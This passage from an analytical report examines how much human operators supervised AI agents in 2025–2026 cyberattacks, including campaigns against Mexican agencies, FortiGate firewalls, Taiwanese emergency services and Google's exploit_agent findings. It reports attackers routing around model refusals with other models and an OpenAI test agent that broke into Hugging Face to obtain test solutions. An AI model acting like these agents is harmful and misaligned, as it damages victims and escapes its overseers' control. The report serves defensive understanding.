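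Even without a takeover, the manual break-ins suggest that the operator had some skill. Miranda writes that the attacker seemed to have intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity, but also sees a "striking lack of technical literacy" in one loosely worded request for a program. Experienced programmers also write loosely to agents, so I give more weight to the break-ins than the wording. The requests for explanations suggest gaps in the operator's knowledge, but the operator could still be competent with more familiar kinds of network.

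Sources differ on how many people ran the campaign. Gambit describes a single operator, Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the campaign to a small group, and Trend Micro leaves both possibilities open. If more than one person was involved, a colleague could have finished a stalled task on a different computer, and the agent's log would not have recorded it.

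Some of the human work also came before the 34 sessions. SOCRadar dates the preparations to November 2025, about a month before the first major activity, and says the operator had organised the project and written prompts in advance.

### No documented takeover

Trend Micro, Check Point Research, SOCRadar and Dragos describe how the operator and the models worked together, but none reports a person taking over a task after the agent failed at it.

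Trend Micro's account of the interruptions concludes that the operator did not fully delegate the campaign and used the agent "primarily as an assistant". Dragos, looking at the water utility, calls Claude the "primary technical executor". These descriptions can both be accurate, because an agent can carry out most of the technical steps while a person decides which ones to attempt. Trend Micro lists sixteen kinds of task that the operator gave the agent, from searching configuration files to copying whole databases.

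Trend Micro reports that in some cases the agent could find no workable route further into a victim's network, and the attackers ultimately failed. It discusses the Mexican and Brazilian campaigns together and doesn't say which one these cases belonged to. Because the attackers failed, we can rule out that a person took over from the agent and succeeded, but Trend Micro doesn't say whether anyone tried.

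The operator had the agent keep notes on each victim, which let later sessions pick up unfinished work. The agent might have resumed a failed task days later and tried a different approach, with no human input beyond a request to carry on. Anyone searching the logs for abandoned tasks would therefore also have to check later sessions, and the 34 sessions can't be treated as 34 separate attempts.

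VentureBeat reports that the attackers sometimes turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped helping. In those cases, the work went to another AI model rather than to a person.

The campaign also made routine use of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. A program sent it data from 305 of the tax authority's servers, and the model turned this data into the 2,597 reports. Check Point Research found that the attacker used this output to set tasks for new Claude sessions, so a person linked the two models. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) quotes Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, as saying that AI-written reports told the operator "exactly which internal targets to attack next". The totals don't show whether the operator followed such advice without much thought, making the decisions only in a formal sense, or used real judgement to choose among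 thousands of reports.

In February, OpenAI said it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply. But Gambit's April inventory attributes 2,597 reports to an OpenAI model. Both can be true if OpenAI was referring to other requests. Disagreements like this show why it helps to have both company records and recovered logs. Anthropic investigated the campaign and banned the accounts, according to VentureBeat, so it could in principle compare its own records with the recovered logs to check whether any sessions are missing.

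### The Monterrey water utility

The clearest stall in the campaign happened at Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Gambit asked Dragos to help analyse this intrusion because it had reached the edge of the utility's operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Dragos examined more than 350 artifacts, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a gateway server between the office network and industrial systems, identified its purpose, classed it as strategically important, and looked for ways in. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had intended to target industrial equipment or knew much about it.

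Claude acted "unprompted" only in the sense that the operator apparently hadn't asked it to look for industrial systems. A person had chosen the utility and asked for a broad survey of its network, and Claude found the gateway while following that instruction. In most of Anthropic's 2026 cases people chose the targets, but here the person chose the organisation and the agent picked out the most consequential target inside it.

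Claude then researched the product and ran many automated login attempts. They all failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems. Dragos's published account doesn't mention a human approving the attempts beforehand, though the operator may have done so.

I would classify what followed as abandonment of the attempt to enter the gateway, because Dragos reports no sign that anyone continued by hand. This does not prove that the operator gave up, since Dragos worked mainly from scripts and a person typing by hand might not have left any.

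Redirection is the more serious alternative. SOCRadar writes that the attacker tried several other methods in the utility's network without success. It also lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bid records among the stolen data. If the operator sent the agent after those records once the logins had failed, that was a redirection. But SOCRadar doesn't give the order of events, and the attacker may have taken the records before Claude noticed the gateway. Work on other victims isn't clear evidence of redirection either. The operator had attacked six government bodies in the first nine days, so that work may not have been a response to the failure in Monterrey.

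It is unclear from this failure whether a more skilled person would have done better. The agent may have been stopped by the target's defences rather than by a lack of knowledge. A login page can also stop a human expert who lacks the password, and SOCRadar credits the utility's patching, maintenance and handling of credentials with limiting the damage.

Dragos wrote that it was not currently seeing attackers use autonomous AI to compromise or disrupt industrial systems, and that current models gave attackers no new capabilities specific to those systems. It was concerned instead that AI makes industrial systems easier for someone already inside an office network to notice. Dragos sells industrial security and recommends more monitoring in the same article, so it had little commercial reason to play down the threat.

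Still, "not observed" depends on what investigators can recognise. Check Point Research argues that commands run by AI resemble skilled human activity closely enough to escape current behavioural controls. If an attacker used an agent against an industrial system and left no record of their conversations with it, investigators might find the damage and assume a person had done all the work.

Ari Ben Am, a fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, drew a bolder conclusion from Monterrey. He told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised knowledge of industrial systems. The case supports him on finding such a system, because Claude supplied knowledge that the operator seems to have lacked. But the attempt ended at a login page, before either needed to know how to operate a water network.

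## Files recovered from low-skilled and multi-agent operations

The operator in the Mexican campaign could break into some networks by hand, but another attacker active in the same weeks had much less skill. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published in February 2026 by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS suspects that the attacker wanted money, and it knows of no link to a state-sponsored group.

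The owners had left the firewalls' management interfaces exposed to the internet, with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker compromised 600 devices in 39 days, or about 15 a day. There were probably fewer victims than devices, because some clusters of devices seemed to belong to a single organisation.

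The attacker used AI mostly to plan the attacks and write the tools. They used at least two commercial models, one as the main planner and programmer and another for extra advice on getting further into a particular network. AWS doesn't describe a model carrying out a break-in by itself. The attacker, or a script the attacker had started, carried out the plans, so the attacks were AI-assisted rather than fully agentic.

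That classification may need revising. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) mentions that an attacker had earlier used CyberStrikeAI in a campaign against FortiGate devices. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source tool that runs AI agents to test a system's defences. The article doesn't say whether this was the campaign AWS investigated. If it was, agents may have done more of the work than AWS's account suggests.

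### Failures in the attacker's own notes

AWS found the campaign's files on a publicly accessible server. They included AI-written attack plans, the victims' firewall settings, the source code of the attacker's tools, and working notes.

The notes record repeated failures inside victims' networks. Sometimes the owner had already patched the service the attacker was targeting. In other cases the necessary ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections) were closed, or the vulnerability did not affect the target's operating system version. The final assessment for one confirmed victim described key systems as "well-protected", with "no vulnerable exploitation vectors". AWS concluded that the attacker had largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attack paths.

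A model may have written some of these notes, since the attacker also used AI for reporting. Claude overstated its successes in the 2025 espionage campaign, but an agent or attacker inclined to exaggerate would have little reason to invent failures. A model could still have misjudged why an attempt failed or ruled out a route too soon.

Some failures in the notes, such as attempts to exploit patched flaws, would have stopped an expert too. AWS's stronger evidence of low skill is how the attacker responded when a plan went wrong. The models produced technically accurate commands and estimated each step's duration and chance of success, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. According to AWS, the attacker could not debug a failed attempt or find another approach when the standard one didn't work. The AI-written tool for surveying networks worked in ordinary cases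 but failed in unusual ones, which AWS considers typical of AI code that nobody has refined much.

When the attacker met stronger defences, they moved on to softer targets. AWS took this as a sign that the attacker's advantage lay in efficiency and scale, and Cybersecurity Dive treated the attacker's difficulty in adapting as further evidence that they were a novice. The notes make AWS's interpretation more convincing because they show the attacker trying and failing before moving on, and a skilled criminal might also skip difficult targets. AWS doesn't say how many of the failures came from the victims' defences and how many from the attacker's own limits.

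### When the person cannot do the step

In the FortiGate campaign, the attacker had to take the next step each time a model finished a plan. This worked well enough for routine steps. The attacker stole complete databases of login credentials from several organisations and targeted their backup servers, which AWS saw as possible preparation for ransomware. The approach failed when a step required judgement that the attacker lacked and the plan did not provide.

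A handoff works only if the person who receives the task can do it. When the agent stalls on a problem that an experienced intruder could solve by hand, someone like the FortiGate attacker can only pick another target or give up.

In one instance, the attacker gave a model a map of a victim's internal network and asked for a plan to reach systems that their existing tools could not. The attacker, who was already stuck, would have had to carry out the plan themselves. AWS doesn't say whether the advice worked.

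The FortiGate campaign would score higher on most measures of human involvement than the 2025 espionage campaign, in which an agent sent the commands and people stepped in at a few decision points. But the people in the FortiGate campaign may well have contributed less expertise.

Better agents could make the skill of the person who takes over matter less. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research arm, describes a Chinese-speaking criminal group, UAT-10147, whose use of agents involved "adaptive troubleshooting" and refining exploits step by step. The FortiGate attacker had struggled with both. Talos saw the group as moving from AI-assisted scripting towards "semi-autonomous" operations. But it credits these abilities to the group as a whole, so they may have come partly from its members.

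### Twelve agents told not to interrupt

Two investigations from autumn 2026 cover attackers who ran many agents at once. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November, describes a 12-agent system that an operator in Taiwan used against emergency services, banks, universities and other organisations. In October, TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, reported on an attacker who ran 44 agents through CyberStrikeAI, mainly against Japanese organisations.

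| | BOSSAI | CyberStrikeAI activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reported reach | Hundreds of organisations targeted in 11 countries, about 10 reached | At least 19 organisations tested, at least 16 of them in Japan |
| Operator's role | Built the system, told the agents not to interrupt, and carried output between them | Unclear beyond running the platform |
| Recorded stalls | Refusals by commercial models and failed attempts on several targets | None mentioned |
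| What followed | Weaker models took over the refused work; the next step after most other failures is unclear | Unknown |
| What investigators could not see | The operator's purpose, and work done away from the server | Which AI models the attacker used, and whether the three attacks TrendAI studied had anyone in common |

The BOSSAI operator told the agents not to bother them, but the system needed the operator's constant attention. Acronis writes that the agents worked together, but this depended on the operator. *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agents could not communicate with one another, so the operator pasted one agent's output into another by hand.

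Carrying text between agents takes almost no skill, and it doesn't mean that any agent has stalled. Of the five events, it most resembles an approval gate, because work waits for a person, but here the person was passing on information and not necessarily giving permission. The operator would appear in a log at every exchange between agents, which an analyst could easily mistake for close expert supervision.

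The clearest stalls were refusals. Commercial models helped build the system but repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator then gave the attacks to local models without these safeguards. Acronis found these models less effective and short of computing power. The operator decided how to respond to each refusal, but another model took over the task, so these were not human takeovers.

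The replacement models then made more work for the operator. They made frequent mistakes and produced large amounts of data, at times more than one person could handle. Even a skilled operator would have struggled to check it all. Anyone who takes a task back from an agent needs time as well as ability, and an operator with a dozen agents has less time for each.

The order not to interrupt also removed some handoffs. The agents skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope, although Acronis thought the operator might have found it valuable. People made this kind of targeting decision themselves in most of Anthropic's 2026 cases, but here the agents made it, and the operator may never have noticed.

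The Hacker News lists how the agents fared against five other targets connected to Taiwan's emergency services. They got into the database of a company that supplies fire-dispatch technology, but an attempt to extend that access failed. They tried to guess logins for a national fire agency's portal, with no confirmed success. At a national disaster-response centre, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist. The list gives each outcome but not who acted next, so we can't tell whether the operator tried any of these steps by hand.

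In *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, Reyes (2026) treats the non-existent flaw as a sign that the agents were error-prone. Conventional scanners also raise false alarms, so this is weak evidence about the agents unless one of them wasted effort on the false alarm.

Reyes' summary is more helpful for working out how often the agents failed. Many of the hundreds of organisations were only on a list or had only had their systems scanned, so counting them all would understate the agents' success rate. The agents broke into ten organisations and attacked about 15 more without a confirmed break-in, which gives a success rate of roughly 40%. The researchers watched for 12 days, and the agents may have worked through more of the list afterwards.

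Acronis is highly confident that one person, based in Hualien City, was behind BOSSAI. But Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reported on 17 November that Taiwanese investigators had identified three suspects and detained two in a case about the alleged sale of ambulance data to funeral homes. The accounts could both be right if one person ran the agents and the others sold the data. Acronis was working from the server and could only presume that the attacker wanted to make money. If the allegation is true, the server's files don't record some of the human work, which could include technical help.

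### Forty-four agents and no operator's notes

The CyberStrikeAI case comes from Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026). ARTEX is another AI system for testing defences that attackers had recently used against companies in Japan and South Korea. TrendAI analysed three servers that other attackers had left exposed and found that AI's role varied widely.

On the first server, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among its 44 agents, from surveying targets to stealing data and writing reports. TrendAI, quoted by The Hacker News, said at least 19 organisations underwent "validation activity", which means tests of whether a suspected weakness was real. The number of successful break-ins may have been lower.

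Each of the 19 had a report in the same format with an index of evidence. TrendAI judged that the platform, not an operator, wrote these reports. Their uniformity is good evidence that software ran and documented the process, but much weaker evidence that nobody was supervising, because a person who reads a report and lets the agents continue may leave no note. The concentration on Japan and the platform's ability to generate fake login pages in Japanese suggest that a person had at least chosen where to attack.

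The Hacker News' account mentions no stall or approval gate, but there may have been some. The three servers also held logs and command histories, which may contain more about the operator than the published findings. In a standardised report, a stall can also look like an ordinary negative result. BOSSAI's files, by contrast, included the agents' conversations.

On the second server, TrendAI found an attack that a person had led over 24 days in August and September, using a language model to plan and write tools faster. In one intrusion, the attacker took land and business records, Windows credentials and email data from a mapping server. The third server belonged to an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January and used AI only to help develop tools and scripts. That operator could probably have taken over a task the AI failed to finish, but had given it little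 to do. We know far less about the skills of the person behind the 44 agents.

Microsoft has since linked CyberStrikeAI to a confirmed break-in at an internet provider, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (December 2026). The intruder accessed subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes. That would have left a person little time to review each server separately, though they could still have approved all three in advance.

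### Which attackers leave their files open

AWS, Acronis and TrendAI could describe these operations in detail because the attackers had protected their files poorly. AWS rated the FortiGate attacker's security as inadequate because the attacker stored plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted alongside the tools. Acronis's researchers at first thought the BOSSAI server, which held more than 90,000 files, was a misconfigured development system.

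Researchers therefore see an unrepresentative group, as with the Mexican campaign, and this selection effect can badly distort their estimates. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 attackers who use agents leave their servers open. If 15 of those 20 give up when an agent stalls, but only 20 of the 80 more careful attackers do, researchers who read the exposed files would estimate that 75% of attackers give up. The true figure is 35%, and reading the same files more closely would not correct the error.

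The direction of the bias in the recovered files is uncertain, because careless attackers aren't always less skilled. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign was both, but the experienced operator of the third server TrendAI described had established practices for managing evidence and still left the server exposed. Careful attackers might also require approval more often, to keep an agent from making a mistake that gives them away, but we can't tell from the recovered files whether they do.

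Investigators have also read files from only a small share of the servers they know about. According to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026), a Japanese-led investigation had found about 1,000 suspected servers since October. JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer emergencies, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Three servers would be 0.3% of the 1,000. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX, and an attacker who had built their own system might be harder to recognise. The presence of such a tool also does not show what a server's operator does when an agent gets stuck.

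Some investigations start from the victims, so they depend less on attackers' mistakes and could in principle find an attacker who had left nothing open to the public. GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) describes one in which a Japanese security company first inferred from forensic logs that AI was probably behind attacks on Japanese firms. The company then examined the server the attacks came from and found ARTEX there. The server's targets included about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry. The company later found six more AI attack servers aimed at Japan, but it cautions that its findings cover only what it could observe.

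Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) analyses a broader set of recovered records, the prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own machines, which ran several commercial AI tools, including Claude Code and Gemini. Logs from many machines are less likely to reflect one operator's habits, but they leave out attackers whose machines Talos could not access.

AI companies can catch an attacker who secures their server, but they would have missed nearly all of BOSSAI's attacks because the attacking agents ran almost entirely on the operator's local models. An attacker who secures their files and runs their own models would escape both detection by AI companies and file recovery, and we know least about how these attackers work with their agents.

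## Attacks reported to have run without a person

The BOSSAI operator told twelve agents not to interrupt, then had to pass output between them by hand. In autumn 2026 Google reported two operations that seem to have needed much less human attention, and described the second as the first of its kind. If agents can now carry out an attack alone, people may have supervised earlier attacks out of caution or habit, or because the models were weaker then.

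Whether an agent can run an attack without a person depends on what counts as the attack. Someone has to choose the targets, set up the system and make use of what it steals, and reports of fully automated attacks often leave those people out. Investigators also tend to find a system's files after the attack, so they may infer what it did from its code.

### Six hours of credential theft

The September case appeared in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how attackers use AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google's incident response unit, Mandiant, traced the theft to an attacker who probably wanted money. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a system of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The system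 compromised thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours.

The agents also dealt with errors as they arose. In the FortiGate campaign, the attacker had struggled whenever a network differed from the AI-written plan. Here, an ordinary technical error didn't necessarily require a person to step in. We don't know how many errors the agents failed to fix, or what happened when they failed.

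News outlets differed on how much the attacker did. ITPro wrote in *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* that the agents managed scanning and troubleshooting "without manual intervention". CyberInsider wrote "without requiring continuous human input", and Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, wrote "with little manual input". All three were paraphrasing the same Google report, but only ITPro's wording rules out the attacker taking over at some point. The other two descriptions would still fit an attacker who stepped in twice to repair the system.

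It is also unclear what the six hours include. According to ITPro's opening sentence, AI agents compromised the cloud system within that time. Later in the article, and in SiliconANGLE's account, the attacker gets in and then deploys the agents. If the second version is right, a person gained the first access, perhaps before the six hours began. The attacker may also have prepared the agents' instructions earlier, since ITPro calls them "preconfigured". The operator in the Mexican campaign began preparing about a month before the first major activity, and the six-hour figure would not include similar preparation here.

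None of the four outlets says who chose the third parties. In a mass theft like this, the attacker could decide once what kind of system to look for and leave the agents to find thousands of examples. That would still be a human decision about targets, although a log would show the agents making nearly all the selections.

The outlets don't say who used the credentials either. Google separately found a server running a platform called Recon. According to CyberInsider, Recon's dashboard could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Dashboards are made for people to view, so someone probably meant to choose among the results. But CyberInsider doesn't connect Recon to the six-hour theft.

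The theft itself is well supported because Mandiant was investigating a real intrusion, but the absence of a person is harder to establish. Prewritten instructions show what the attacker meant the agents to handle, but only a record of the session would show whether anyone typed anything while they ran. Headlines can also leave out a person's role even when it is known. The title of The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) presents the agents as the attackers, and only the summary mentions the person who used them.

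Google, by contrast, had not seen anyone deploy a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, SiliconANGLE reports. A China-linked espionage group had tried, without success, to build a system that would do the early work of an intrusion by itself.

### From a security patch to a break-in

Google changed its assessment two months later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November edition is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which refers to a system called exploit_agent. When a software company publishes a security patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In exploit_agent, several language models did this for popular web applications, identifying the flaws, writing attacks and launching them.

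*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believed nobody was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". However, the files contain several signs of a person around it.

A person probably chose what kind of victims to target. Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, and a patch determines which software is open to attack but not the victims' country or industry. However, Google inferred this preference from victims' data on a single server, and that data may have come from only one batch of a wider campaign.

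Someone also had to set the system up. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, quotes a Russian comment in a configuration file with an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". The mention of a chat suggests that the reader was building the system in conversation with someone, quite possibly an AI assistant that also wrote the comment. If so, a model may have built much of the system while a person supplied the accounts. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, adds that the system was described as a "pilot" in a comment. People usually watch a trial run more closely than an established process, so the operator may have been watching even if the system never asked for approval.

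We know less about what happened after a break-in. The server held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping hidden access. One script removed rival attackers' hidden access. An agent, or a person who took over after the break-in, could have run these scripts. The press accounts don't identify who ran them or who used the data.

The evidence for the break-ins is partly indirect. Markovic writes that it came from the exposed server. The code shows that the system could attack without permission, and the stolen data shows that somebody had broken in somewhere. To connect the two, investigators would need a record matching a particular break-in to an attack the system wrote. Google may have such a record. Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the attacker had automated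 the whole sequence, up to using the flaw "to gain unauthorised access to organisations".

In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer science professor at Queensland University of Technology, described the finding more carefully, saying the system was "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in". Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Vanderlee's statement is a good reason to think some attacks succeeded, but without a count we can't tell whether the system usually worked or only succeeded a few times by luck.

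Other attacks from the same weeks suggest that failures were common. After a software project patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most did not work and were probably AI-generated. When an unattended system produces a useless exploit, it can move on to the next target without handing work back to a person. It can therefore run unattended for weeks and still fail at most of what it attempts.

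Most of the other agent activity Google described in November was less autonomous than exploit_agent. Riley reports that attackers used open-source tools to automate separate steps of live intrusions. One attacker used a tool called CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and another used a customised system to scan organisations across Asia from late August to early October. Google expects "reduced human involvement" as such tools improve, which implies people are still involved in many of these operations.

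### What Google's "first" adds

Journalists and lawyers had described an attack in similar terms a year before. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) called Anthropic's GTG-1002 case the first documented "fully automated cyberattack". *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, described "minimal human involvement", which was closer to Anthropic's account, since people had approved several steps.

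Google Threat Intelligence Group announced a different first in May 2026. It had found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit. It based this on the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. The style is reasonable evidence of who wrote the code, but it doesn't show who decided to use it. People had planned a mass attack, and Google thinks it may have stopped them before they launched it.

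These claims cover different parts of an attack.

| Claim | Where the AI's part begins | Where it ends | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Surveying a chosen target | Sorting stolen data | Chose targets, built the framework and approved certain steps |
| Google, May 2026 | Helping to find an unknown flaw | Helping to write an exploit | Planned the mass attack |
| Google, September 2026 | Planning and building the theft, after the first break-in | Collecting credentials | Gained the first access and supplied the instructions |
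| Google, November 2026 | Studying a new patch | Breaking in | Set up the system and probably chose the kind of victim |

The 2025 campaign, GTG-1002, covered more of the attack than the automated sequence of exploit_agent, the November system, but its agent had to stop for people. The November system appears to have run a shorter part of the attack without such stops. It did not need the approval that GTG-1002 required before a break-in. The November attack would count as fully automated if an attack ends when the intruder gets in, but the published evidence does not show full automation through to the sale or reading of the stolen data.

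Dropping that approval may not have been new, since one of the criminal operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report had already done so. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) describes the cases in that report as "autonomous cyber operations". Vanderlee called exploit_agent "the first example that we identified", which leaves room for earlier cases. Otto's headline omitted this qualification and called it the first fully automated AI cyberattack.

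It is also unclear what Google had ruled out in September. SiliconANGLE's version covers all fully autonomous pipelines, so the November finding would reverse it. CyberInsider's version covers only the automated discovery and use of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The November system worked from published patches, so the finding would not reverse that version. Finding an unknown flaw is usually harder than working backwards from a fix, and an attacker whose system can only work from fixes depends on software companies to reveal the flaws first.

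### What "without a human in the loop" rules out

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. Information Age reported that exploit_agent could attack "without seeking human approval or requiring additional instructions". That rules out an approval step during the attack, but a person could still have watched the results, stopped the system when it went wrong, or finished an intrusion that it could not. Costello's "without a person steering each step" is a weaker claim, because it would be true even if a person steered some of the steps.

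Google uses similar language for systems that clearly had operators. In May it described PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses a language model to operate the victim's phone, as an example of software acting "devoid of human supervision". The model chose the individual actions, but someone else set the goal, which the program received separately from its built-in prompt. The operators could also relaunch the program.

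Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* quotes Google as saying in the September report that attackers were creating systems that could make decisions "without the need for human oversight". Google also said in that report that it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines in real attacks. Both statements can be true if the first refers to choices within a task and the second to the whole operation, but a reader who saw only the first would probably conclude that people were no longer involved.

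Google also announced in November that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was more restrained, and told Newsweek that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues" with greater speed and scale. His description fits the evidence better. It may also explain why people could step back from this part of the work first, because a known flaw in common software poses much the same problem on every target and an operator has less to decide each time.

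### The Hugging Face intrusion

The case that went furthest without a person was an accidental intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in July 2026 and said it was driven "end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system". *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the agent carried out thousands of actions and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The agent gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that it had tampered with public models or datasets.

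OpenAI then found that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. The company had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke in to get them.

In this case the agent chose the target. OpenAI's staff had built the test and set the goal, but nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Otto writes that the agent did not appear to be aiming at specific targets, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's explanation that the models had a particular reason to go there. The agent also stole the data for its own use. Criminals have generally handled profiting from stolen data themselves, but this agent could use the data immediately, so the attack could reach its goal without that last human step.

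This makes the intrusion strong evidence of capability. McKerchar concludes in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, an analysis by the security company Sophos, that the intrusion proves models "are capable of an end-to-end intrusion". After July 2026, it would be hard to argue that an agent always needs a person to get from one stage to the next.

The incident is weak evidence about misuse because there was no criminal operator and therefore no handoff. McKerchar calls it "more of a containment story than an attacker story". OpenAI had reduced the models' usual tendency to refuse hacking tasks, and one of the models was not available to the public, so an ordinary criminal would have started with models less useful for hacking. The agent was also noisy, and existing security systems detected it. A spy who needed to stay hidden for months might have wanted to supervise it for that reason alone,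 however capable it was.

Victims can sometimes recognise an autonomous agent without seeing its conversations. In this incident, Hugging Face concluded from its own evidence that an agent had carried out the attack autonomously, days before OpenAI explained where it came from. OpenAI's records then supported that conclusion, providing a rare check on a victim's inference. But one correct judgement isn't enough to estimate how often investigators would reach the same conclusion when a person was quietly approving the agent's actions.

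Gizmodo mentions another hack by OpenAI's agents that became public in early September, although OpenAI had reportedly known about it for some time. If companies can delay disclosing such accidents, the public record may understate how often agents have broken into real systems without anyone telling them to.

### Looking for a hidden operator

In September 2026 another apparently unattended attack hit a Spanish company. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans*, reported on 17 September that an agent had scanned the company's systems for weaknesses and then accessed files and data. The investigation was still under way, so the label "autonomous" was provisional. The agent could have taken these steps alone, or an operator could have read the scan results and told it to continue. Until investigators find the attacker's files or a model provider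 identifies the account, the case adds little to the evidence that such attacks can run without a person.

Traces on a victim's systems can show that an agent was at work, but not that its operator was absent. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a Unit 42 report, describes campaigns in which attackers' agents left distinctive traces while using standard tools. Google similarly found that current agent systems "trade stealth for velocity".

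Speed also doesn't prove that an attack ran without a person. In August, attackers exploited flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, and hit hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that one break-in led to control of the victim's network within minutes. Information Age says the attackers used language models to compile target lists as well as to run the attacks, so the agents had some part in choosing victims. A person could still have approved the lists beforehand.

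When investigators gain access to an attacker's server, they often find a person behind it. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, an October report by the security company VULONE, attributes 66 AI-driven operations to one operator, who reached 48 systems in 16 days. That is about four operations a day, few enough for one person to start each of them and check on it several times. The term "AI-driven" does not indicate how closely the operator supervised them.

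The scale of a December case makes that kind of attention much less feasible. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147's Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* summarises Cisco Talos's study of 6,360 files from UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking group that Talos had described as moving towards semi-autonomous attacks. The logs cover scans of more than 650,000 systems. Against one type of hosting software, the attackers ran commands on 24 of 13,028 machines, or about one in 540. The group's successful break-ins used old flaws that vendors had already patched. No operator could have followed every attempt, but one person could easily have reviewed all 24 successes and decided which to pursue.

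## Counts across many reported cases

The files from UAT-10147 give a success rate for only one group. Measuring how often attackers leave the work to agents, and how often people have to step back in, requires counts across many groups. Two collections are large enough to attempt such counts: *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of reported attacks, and Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned. Both contain plenty about what attackers used AI for, but very little about what happened when the AI got stuck.

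### 289 published attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a list compiled by the newsletter writer Miessler, who says he built it to find out how much attackers were really using AI (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). On 17 November 2026, it held 289 cases dating back to 2023. Each case is one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has publicly reported, and in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI.

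The list classifies 25 cases (9%) as attacks that AI ran on its own, 67 (23%) as semi-autonomous and 197 (68%) as AI assisting a person. It grades the strength of the evidence separately.

| Evidence grade | Cases | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as company records or recovered prompts |
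| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code that a model seems to have written |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

The evidence grade covers only whether attackers used AI, not how much of the work they left to it. A confirmed case in the "ran on its own" group can therefore have strong evidence that AI was used but little evidence that it ran without human help. Google's evidence on exploit_agent was also stronger on AI use than on autonomy.

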